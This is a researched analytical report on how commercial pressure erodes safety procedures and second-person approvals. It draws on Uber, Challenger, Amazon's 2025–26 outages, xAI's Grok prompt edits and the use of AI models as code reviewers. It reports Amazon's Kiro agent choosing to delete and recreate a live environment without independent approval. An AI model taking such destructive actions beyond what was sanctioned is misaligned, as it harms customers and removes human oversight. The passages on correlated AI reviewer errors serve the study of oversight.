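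In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, says the auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

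The department had bypassed a procedure of its own. DLA Piper reports that when deciding whether companies had broken the law, it neither used its "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt note that it declined to look for violations beyond those people complain about, to research why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found.

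Those 17 findings are potential violations, and several might concern one company. But all 32 companies had published an audit, which probably makes them more diligent than average. The audit that produced the 17 findings is strongest as evidence about the enforcer. In the earlier inequality, the fine matters little when the chance that anyone imposes it is close to zero.

### The Uber crash of March 2018

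The most thorough account of a deployer's failure concerns a self-driving test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

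Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking system was designed to handle. Uber had designed the system not to brake in such an emergency and to rely on the human operator. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

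Uber had removed other protections earlier. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Volvo later ran 20 simulations, and the car avoided the crash in 17, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Uber had also moved to a single operator in each test vehicle. A second operator could have watched the road or noticed that the first was not watching it.

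Like Cigna's doctors, the remaining operator was there to catch the software's mistakes. She had enough time to do it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Her difficulty was staying attentive, because people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it. Investigators call this automation complacency. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk and had supervised its operators ineffectively, although a camera in the car was recording where they looked.

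The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", as Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports.

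After the crash, Uber made technical, operational and organisational changes. For example, it made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving, which the board found reduced the risk. Uber could therefore run its tests with this extra protection. However, the board's statement of probable cause mentions no deadline or saving, so the case shows how a company can remove its safeguards, but not that commercial pressure was the reason.

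### What surveys, audits and investigations can establish

A survey can estimate how many people admit to a behaviour, but it is a much worse way to establish which rule they broke or whether the breach defeated the rule's purpose. For example, KPMG's respondents could have uploaded a confidential customer list or a harmless sales brochure.

Auditors can make that judgement because they compare conduct with a written requirement. Their weakness is that they may not see every relevant case. New York's auditors could assess the bias audits that companies had published, but an employer that had wrongly decided it needed no audit would have published nothing for them to assess.

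Accident investigators can establish how several decisions combined to cause harm and which safeguard would probably have prevented it. They investigate cases where something went badly wrong, so they cannot say how many other companies run the same risks without a crash. The NTSB also does not assign blame or legal liability, although news reports of its findings often suggest that it does.

Measuring how long reviewers spend on each case would help with all of these problems. Cigna's records showed 1.2 seconds per case, which is hardly enough time for a review. Software that records an electronic signature can also record whether the reviewer opened the file and for how long. A long interval would not prove that the reviewer had thought about the case, but auditors could use very short ones to decide which cases to check.

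## How does commercial pressure turn into a skipped step?

A company that releases a model two weeks early keeps the extra revenue, while other people suffer most of the harm if the release goes wrong. Skipping a test can therefore be profitable for the company even when it does more harm than good overall. But few people who skip a step make this calculation explicitly, and some of the best-studied accidents happened in organisations whose staff believed they were being careful.

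### When skipping pays

Let *V* be the value to a company of releasing a model one day earlier, and *d* the number of days it saves by skipping a step. Let *q* be the added chance of serious harm, *L* the total harm if it happens, and *s* the share of that harm the company bears through lawsuits, fines and lost business. Skipping pays the company when

*V* × *d* > *q* × *s* × *L*

A hypothetical developer could save 14 days by skipping its safeguard tests. Each day is worth $2 million, so it would gain $28 million. Skipping the tests adds a 1 in 200 chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm, and the company would bear 10% of that. Its expected cost is $5 million, so on average it comes out $23 million ahead. The expected harm to society as a whole, including the company, is $50 million.

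Skipping the step would be profitable unless the company had to bear at least 56% of the harm. It is unlikely to bear that much of the harm from a very large accident, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once the harm exceeds what the company owns, the share it bears (*s*) shrinks as the harm (*L*) grows, and its expected cost stops rising.

The earlier inequality, *p* × *C* > *G*, covered punishment for the bypass itself, whether or not anyone was harmed. Such a fine adds to the right-hand side here. The fine in the earlier example would only double the expected cost of skipping, to $10 million, still far below $28 million.

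A rival's launch works on the other side of the inequality, by raising *V*. Suppose a day's delay originally costs the developer only $300,000. Skipping the tests would then gain it $4.2 million, less than the $5 million expected cost, so it runs them. Then a rival announces a similar model for the following week, and customers who are about to sign year-long contracts start comparing the two. A day is now worth $2 million. The tests are as useful as they were before the announcement, but skipping them has become profitable. The rival faces the same sum, so two companies can each skip tests that either would have run if it had been alone in the market. (Whether competition excuses a company for dropping a commitment is a separate matter.)

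*V* is much easier to estimate than *q*. A sales team can estimate two weeks of revenue, but testers may have no good way to tell a risk of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 2,000, and the test that might help is often the one managers want to skip. At 1 in 2,000, the company's expected cost falls to $500,000. A manager who wants to go ahead can usually find a value of *q* that justifies it, and may do so in good faith.

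### How work drifts towards danger

A company can end up skipping steps without anyone calculating whether it is worth it. Rasmussen (1997) explained how in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drawing on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He pictured work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries: the point where the organisation fails economically, the point where the workload exceeds what staff will accept, and the point where the work is no longer safe.

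Within these boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compared this to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Two steady pressures give the movement a direction. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Together, these pressures push work towards the boundary of safe operation, although nobody is trying to cross it.

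Rasmussen thought that layered defences make it harder for people to notice that they are approaching the boundary. If a plant has several safeguards against the same accident and somebody neglects one, nothing visible happens. The danger depends on whether people in other departments have kept up the other safeguards, which the person who neglected theirs usually can't see.

He illustrated this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. The operations managers had also put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a route where the berth's design changed how the crew docked. People in several parts of the business, at different times, were trying to keep their own operations cheap and punctual. Similarly, in the invented release, the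 testers might shorten the evaluations because the specialists will attack the safeguards later, and the specialists might then shorten their attacks because the evaluations looked good.

Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but in Rasmussen's view they work only while somebody keeps them going. A wider safety margin may not help much either, because people tend to adapt and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it. That is difficult when nobody knows exactly where the boundary is. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a page from an online course, points out that new technology can also move it. An AI developer that releases a more capable model every few months probably has to find the boundary again each time.

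Rasmussen's account describes the process without measuring it, and he supported it with court reports on accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has pointed out that an investigator who searches the history of an accident will almost always find departures from procedure, but may find as many in work that ended safely. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argues that such variation is normally a "drift to success", as people learn to handle conditions that the rules did not cover. *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports both objections and replies that drift also includes changes in how people perceive risk. That is a fair answer, but it means that counting departures is not enough to show that an organisation is becoming less safe.

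Temporary pressure can lower a standard permanently, and there is better data on this part of the process. American customers' satisfaction with services fell by nine points between 1994 and 1997, and in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) asked whether ordinary management could produce such a decline. They built a mathematical model of a consumer lending centre at a major British bank and calibrated it with statistical estimates, interviews, observation and the bank's records. In the model, temporary rises in demand, combined with the centre's rules on staffing, overtime and quality targets, permanently lowered the standard of service.

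Suppose staff normally spend an hour on each loan application and cut this to 50 minutes during a busy month. Managers see that the work got done and plan next year's staffing around 50 minutes. When demand falls back to normal, there are no longer enough people to spend an hour on each application, so 50 minutes becomes the standard and the starting point for the next busy month.

Oliva and Sterman also found that the erosion lost the bank revenue, and the incentive formula cannot explain a shortcut that costs the company money. They suggest that services are vulnerable partly because they are intangible and labour-intensive. Safety testing is both, since a hurried test and a thorough one each end in a report, and people's time is the easiest thing to cut. But they studied one lending centre, where the worst outcome was an unhappy customer, so applying the result to AI testing is an extrapolation.

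### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets, had failed. NASA had known about the weakness for years. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) recounts that engineers had found burnt or eroded seals after 14 of the previous 24 flights. The damage was becoming more frequent, appearing on nine of the last ten flights, and in some cases it had reached the backup seals.

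NASA had put the shuttle's booster seals in its most serious category, for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. This placed a formal constraint on launches, but managers waived it each time, citing earlier missions that had returned safely. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, suggested that NASA treat the problem as "closed", although nobody had solved it. One manager later explained that because NASA expected the seals to erode, the erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly".

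On the evening before the launch, the forecast was for about −1 °C. Thiokol's engineers warned that the seals might not work in such cold, and NASA's managers told them to supply evidence. They didn't have enough, because nobody had done enough testing to know how the seals behaved below 12 °C. The engineers were being asked to show that the launch was unsafe, when normally the people who want to launch have to show that it is safe. As a result, the lack of tests counted against the engineers, although it was a good reason to wait.

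In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had used NASA's accepted procedures, including its procedure for waivers, and had sincerely believed that the launch was safe. She had been looking for a case in which an organisation broke its own rules, and at first she assumed that this was one. The official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind", as she told Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her book instead described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which each safe flight with damaged seals made the damage look more ordinary, and the next decision started from this lower standard.

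Launch delays had put NASA under pressure and probably made its managers more reluctant to wait. But on Vaughan's account, much of the pressure's effect came years earlier, when accepting the damage was cheaper than stopping flights to redesign the joint. By 1986 the managers no longer thought the seals were a reason to stop, so they did not have to choose between safety and the schedule. NASA is a public agency without customers to lose to a rival, so the case shows the effect of schedules and budgets rather than of competition.

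Sedlar and colleagues also describe a count of the anomalies that NASA reported on each shuttle mission. The numbers fell over time before the Challenger disaster, and again before the loss of Columbia in 2003. The researchers who made the count thought it more likely that staff had got used to the problems and stopped reporting them than that engineers had fixed them.

### Why a clean record misleads

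NASA's managers treated a run of safe flights as evidence that the seals were safe enough. This mistake is easy to make because a dangerous practice usually produces a long run of good results. Suppose each skipped test carries a 1 in 200 risk of serious harm. The chance of getting through 20 skips without harm is (199/200)²⁰, or about 90%. Managers can then cite 20 successful releases as evidence of safety, and anyone who argues for restoring the tests has no failure to cite in response.

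Those 20 clean releases are almost no evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the risk is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000. The chance of 20 clean releases is about 90% if the risk is 1 in 200 and about 99% if it is 1 in 2,000. The 20 releases should therefore raise the manager's confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to about 52%. It would take about 600 clean releases in a row for the chance of such a run at a risk of 1 in 200 to fall below 5%, the usual threshold for calling that risk implausible.

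Skipping the test looks safer from inside one company than it does across the industry. If ten companies each skip the test 20 times, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them causes serious harm. Yet on average nine of the ten will have caused none, and each of those nine could conclude that its own shortcuts are safe.

This arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same. AI developers release increasingly capable models, so a record built on last year's models may understate the risk of this year's. It also assumes that people learn nothing from a skipped step except whether an accident followed. NASA had more information than that, because its engineers could inspect the recovered boosters and see the burnt seals. But managers took these warnings as reassurance because the shuttle had survived each time.

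### Warnings that do not arrive and rules that do no work

Vaughan also found that information about the seals had not reached everybody who needed it. She called this structural secrecy, a term that *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, uses for poor communication between the layers of the agency's administration. It can happen without anyone hiding anything, because specialists write for other specialists, managers read summaries, and each summary drops some of the doubts in the one before it. According to AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), an online summary of Vaughan's book, she identified this scattering of knowledge as a cause alongside schedule pressure.

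*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as its main example of structural secrecy. Operators had learned to deal with small faults without reporting or analysing them, because they couldn't treat each one as a crisis. When a valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, the operators could not work out what the reactor was doing. Parts of the organisation had relevant information, but it never reached the people with the knowledge and authority to use it.

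There was a similar gap in the Hugging Face incident between the OpenAI team that saw the first signs in May and the leaders who handled the response in July. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that AI companies are too easily reassured by past success. On the public record, it is a better example of warnings that did not reach leaders.

Some procedures have little connection to the work from the start. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many formal rules when researchers kept finding that people often broke them. They argued that rules bring legitimacy. An organisation with the departments, policies and procedures that people expect can more easily get money and support and defend itself against claims of negligence, whether or not the rules improve its work.

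Applying these rules strictly would often get in the way of the work, so organisations let practice diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, and everybody assumes that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Meyer and Rowan call this the "logic of confidence and good faith" and do not regard it as fraud. It can even help, because committed staff sort out problems informally. But an inspection might reveal the gap between rules and practice, so organisations tend to keep inspections rare or make them ceremonial.

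If this is right, a procedure adopted for legitimacy is easy to cut short under commercial pressure. A developer gets much of the credit for a safety framework when it publishes the document. If it then cuts the tests behind the framework from ten days to three, it saves a week and keeps that credit, as long as nobody outside checks. Cigna's batches of signed denials show that paperwork can look complete when almost no work was done.

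Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge results, as with schools, and less where customers can inspect the product. An AI developer's customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but they can't easily tell whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. The company's capability tests may therefore stay closely connected to the real work while its safety tests become disconnected from it. This is a conjecture, because Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and illustrations, not measurements. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint that some AI auditing and documentation practices are risk-reduction rituals, which people perform without considering how they would make anything safer.

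### The 33 studies of normalised deviance

Researchers have applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and other dangerous workplaces. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers and kept 33. Four of the excluded papers dealt only with the space shuttle.

Many of the 33 describe shortcuts taken to save time. Train drivers said they were more likely to break procedures when they were running late. Some clinicians disconnected patients' monitors before the end of an operation so that the next could start sooner. Others reported that people became less careful about old safeguards when new ones were added, because they treated the addition as a solution rather than a backup. An AI developer might make the same mistake by shortening its tests because it had installed a new monitoring system.

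Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Risk normalisation, meaning that people had got used to the danger itself, appeared in only three of those 14, but in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. Pressure may therefore lead to skipped steps in different ways in different sectors. A nurse who skips a check to reach another patient faster is trading one risk of harm against another, while an oil company that skips one is more often trading risk against output.

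This literature shows that many researchers have found the idea useful, but not that it is true. Sedlar and colleagues describe most of it as conceptual, did not score the papers for quality, and call their own framework preliminary. They searched for papers that used the terms "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", so they would have missed studies of organisations where standards held. They also excluded industries without an obvious physical danger, such as finance, which may resemble AI companies more closely than oil rigs do. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence that these dynamics are structural in organisations that manage risk under competitive pressure, but 33 papers selected in this way cannot support so strong a claim.

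### Does the theory fit AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest case that commercial pressure leads to skipped steps. They trace four mechanisms from earlier research (production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight) through the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four now operate in AI companies. They also think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA was, because NASA had mature procedures to drift away from. AI companies are young and have few settled standards, so whatever the industry does tends to become the standard.

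Their most distinctive claim is that drift happens through rule-following. A company could complete every safety process it has and still be heading for disaster, because those processes have come to allow more risk. Challenger fits this well, since the waivers went through the proper channels. The closest AI case is probably GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI said its own framework did not require the disputed safeguards. Other cases don't fit because someone broke a commitment or a rule. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised, and some employees paste company data into chatbots their employers have banned.

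Barkett and colleagues chose three historical cases, all disasters, because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. They say that the cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". This is a sensible way to study a mechanism, but it leaves out organisations that faced the same pressures and did not fail. Without those, it is impossible to say whether an organisation with all four mechanisms has a one in two or a one in a thousand chance of disaster.

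Their evidence from inside AI companies is also thin. They say that people arguing for caution must now overcome those arguing for speed, as at NASA. But the works they cite for this include a theoretical model of an AI race and a book from 2014, neither of which can show how companies make release decisions today. They also claim that the mechanisms appeared one at a time in the historical cases and together in AI, but their own account of Challenger includes both production pressure and false assurance.

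Recent incidents better support the burden-of-proof argument. OpenAI invited staff to the GPT-4o launch party before testing began, which suggests that its leaders expected the launch to go ahead unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed the burden for its most severe alerts, and the activity can now continue only if responders show that the alert is false. It did the same with Astra, when it treated being unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities as enough reason to tighten its safeguards. NASA's managers did the opposite with the seals. Companies can therefore move the burden of proof back, at least after a public failure.

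Barkett and colleagues concede that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that departures of safety staff and rewritten safety policies are as consistent with honest learning as with drift. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but people can disagree about whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a fault at all. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift in AI more worrying, because nobody can correct what they can't see. It also makes the theory harder to test.

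### Drift or calculation

The main rival explanation is that managers skip steps knowingly. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* calls this the "amoral calculator" model, which she rejected as an explanation for Challenger. On this view, companies decide whether to obey a rule by checking whether *p* × *C* > *G*, allowing for their chances of delaying a penalty as well as avoiding it.

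Which explanation is correct affects which remedies might work. A larger fine should deter managers who weigh costs against gains, but it may have little effect on those who don't think they are taking a risk. Both explanations could also be true of the same company at different times. A manager might knowingly shorten a test to meet one deadline, and successors who never heard about the deadline might treat the shorter test as normal.

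Evidence from periods when the pressure eases would help to tell calculation from drift. If managers calculated that a rival's coming launch justified cutting a test from ten days to three, they should restore the ten days once speed is worth less. If the standard has drifted, the test will stay at three days, much as the British lending centre's service stayed worse after demand had fallen. Comparing the length of the same test over a dozen releases, some rushed and some not, could show which pattern a company follows. If OpenAI kept its promise after GPT-4o to allow more time for analysis, that counts against drift.

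Internal documents would be more direct evidence, provided that people wrote them before they knew the outcome. Calculating managers, who knew the risk was serious and weighed it against the gain, would have a motive to keep that comparison out of the files. Managers whose standards had drifted would record in routine paperwork why they thought the risk was acceptable, as NASA's did. Cigna did calculate what it would save by adding the nerve test to its list, but this doesn't settle what its managers believed, because they may have thought the company was entitled to reject those claims.

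Barkett and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could run with public documents. Researchers would compare the dates of successive versions of companies' safety policies with the dates of safety findings and of competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Policy changes should follow safety findings if companies are learning, and competitive events if they are drifting. The test could distinguish learning from drift, but not drift from calculation, because managers weighing the pros and cons would also loosen their rules when a rival launched.

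## Why do approvals by a second person fail when AI does the work?

Separation of duties is harder to apply when an AI agent does the work. It is often unclear who counts as the author, who counts as the approver, and whether the approver has time to check anything. The best-documented case is Amazon, which had outages in December 2025 and March 2026 while it was pushing its engineers to use AI. Amazon disputes much of what journalists reported about the outages.

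### Amazon's drive to use AI

In July 2025, Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent that it both uses and sells. Employees told the Financial Times that the company had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking adoption closely. An internal leaderboard ranked staff by how much they used the tools. Some ran trivial tasks to raise their scores, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon had told staff that the scores would not affect performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching anyway.

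Amazon later withdrew the leaderboard. The Decoder reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) shared a memo telling engineers that measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes were "deeply flawed". It added that Amazon had not given up on these measures altogether because they had so far correlated well with results.

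A usage target can discourage review without requiring anyone to skip it, because it rewards engineers for handing work to an AI tool but not for checking the result. An engineer who spends an afternoon carefully reading an agent's code gains nothing on the usage leaderboard.

### The December outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, for 13 hours in part of mainland China.

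Employees said Amazon treated each AI tool as an extension of its operator and gave it the operator's permissions. A change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not require it. Employees gave the same account of an earlier disruption involving an older assistant, Amazon Q.

In a February 2026 rebuttal, Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", though a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event did happen, but elsewhere in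 Amazon.

Amazon sells Kiro and has an obvious reason to blame the user. The Financial Times relied on anonymous employees, some of whom were sceptical of the tools. But the two accounts of the missing approval are quite consistent. Amazon says one engineer's role had too many permissions, and the employees say nobody else had to approve. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that a second approval had been customary but the software had not enforced it.

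Neither account shows that the engineers skipped the approval to meet the usage target. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon may be right, since nobody has published the error rates needed to compare.

### The March outages and the rule on senior approval

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders. On 5 March, the site went down for nearly six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says that Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, helped cause the 2 March incident. The 5 March outage followed a change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process.

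The larger outage therefore looks like the result of an ordinary skipped approval, and these accounts do not connect it with AI. Other failures apparently had similar causes. According to Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Treadwell traced some failures since the third quarter of 2025 to basic safeguards that were "either lacking or bypassed", including a requirement for two people to authorise code changes.

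Treadwell asked staff to attend a meeting on 10 March about the outages. In the briefing note, he wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. He also listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a feature of the recent incidents. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. Whoever deleted it may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment.

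In a second rebuttal in March, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims, and it denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI.

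Amazon's denial of the senior-approval rule is broader in one report than in another. The company told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that Amazon denied only that they need it for *every* such change. A senior manager seems to have announced the rule in writing, and the company says it is not in force. It may never have taken effect, or it may have applied only to some teams.

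Amazon reportedly tightened approvals on about 335 critical retail systems in a 90-day "code safety reset". Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The reset appears to cover all kinds of changes, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial that it had a special rule for AI. It also fits the evidence better than a special rule would, because the costliest outage followed a missing approval rather than a known AI mistake.

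### Unreviewed changes at xAI and Microsoft

People can also bypass a second approval when they change an AI system themselves. A chatbot's system prompt is the instructions it receives before each conversation, and editing a few words can alter its answers to millions of users. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

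On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The next day, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

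Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the update had been live for 16 hours. The company did not say that anyone had avoided review this time, so the incident does not prove that xAI broke its promise. But either the review did not cover that code, or it did and a reviewer let the change through. The promised monitoring also failed to stop the problem quickly. xAI did publish prompts, which let outsiders see some of Grok's instructions.

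In an earlier example, OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models, then confirmed that they had included an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not approved. The confirmation is better evidence than Kokotajlo's secondhand account because it went against Microsoft's interest. The board had formal authority, but Microsoft could evidently start the test without the board's approval.

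### How one person can pass for two

Shared permissions are the simplest reason that a second approval fails. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the system treats its actions as the engineer's, so the agent can do anything the engineer could do alone. An engineer would probably ask a colleague before deleting a live system by hand, but an agent may delete it in the middle of a long series of steps that nobody is watching.

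Giving the agent its own account creates a different problem. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to write a change, the agent submits it under its own name, and the engineer approves it. The software records two users, as a two-person rule requires, but only the engineer who wanted the change has looked at it. A company that counts agents as authors therefore has to require approval from someone other than the person who gave the agent its task.

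Emergency access can have a similar effect. Many companies let staff on call change a live system without waiting for approval, because a fault at night may do more harm than an unreviewed repair. The exception becomes routine if nobody removes the extra permissions afterwards, or if staff find that the emergency route is faster for ordinary work. An agent with the same permissions could then use that route for every task. Amazon has not said how its engineer came to have such broad permissions in December, so it is unclear whether this happened there.

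Approvers also need enough standing to refuse. A junior engineer who reviews a manager's project may depend on that manager for a promotion, and may assume that puzzling code is correct because its author is more experienced. AI makes this worse by letting people submit work beyond their expertise. For example, a junior engineer can ask an agent for a change to a payment system that neither the engineer nor an equally junior reviewer understands. The rule in Treadwell's note would have brought in a more senior person.

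It would also have given the senior people a lot to read. Suppose one senior engineer supervises six juniors who each submit ten AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes each, the 60 reviews would take 15 hours. Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly among middle managers, according to Roytburg, and another 16,000 in January. Engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon denies that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

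### More changes than anyone can read

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If reviewers had worked the same hours and divided them evenly across the code, a change that once got a 45-minute review would now get one minute.

Engineers can spend more time on reviews now that AI does much of the writing. But if an engineer who used to review code for one hour in an eight-hour day reviewed it all day, the time for each change would rise only from one minute to eight, which is still less than a fifth of the original 45. This calculation treats all code as equally hard to review. In practice, thousands of lines of routine tests may need only a glance, and a company can use automated checks for much of the rest. Somebody still has to decide which changes are routine, though,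 and may decide wrongly under pressure.

Data from other companies is less dramatic. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more changes and that changes spent 91% longer in review. Reviewers may have been more careful, changes may have been larger, or more of them may have been waiting in a queue. Whatever the cause, the delay gives managers a reason to relax the review. Careful review also depends on time for focused, uninterrupted work. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a workplace-monitoring firm, in which that time fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools.

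Repetition wears reviewers down even when they have time. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers the usual model of human approval broken for this reason. Uber had a similar problem with automation complacency, which it did too little to prevent after cutting the number of operators in each test car from two to one.

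### Does a second AI count as a second person?

Another AI model could do the review when there are too few human reviewers. It can read every change within minutes, doesn't get tired and has no bonus that depends on a launch date. But it can replace a human approver only if it guards well enough against error and self-interest.

To catch errors, a reviewer has to make different mistakes from the author, and AI models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so that models don't count as similar merely because both are good. On a question with three equally plausible wrong answers, two unrelated models that both err would agree a third of the time by chance. The study found that errors were correlated, much more strongly among accurate models and among those from the same developer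 or with the same underlying design. Part of this correlation may be harmless, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and good models may be more likely to choose them. But a company that uses a developer's best model to write code and the same developer's next-best model to review it has probably chosen two models that make similar mistakes.

If each checker makes one mistake in ten, as in the earlier figures, and their mistakes are unrelated, one bad change in a hundred gets through. If the reviewing model overlooks six in ten of the author's mistakes because it shares many of the same blind spots, six in a hundred get through. The company might not realise this, because its records would show the reviewer agreeing with the author in both cases.

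*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) deals with this last difficulty. When two models agree that a claim is true, their agreement alone cannot show whether they are both right or both wrong. The researchers therefore also used pairs of contradictory claims. If both models accept both claims in a pair, they must share at least one error, even if nobody knows the right answer. The researchers also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to pick out the agreements most likely to be false. The study covers models judging fixed claims, and the researchers note that errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another's work, as is usual in code review.

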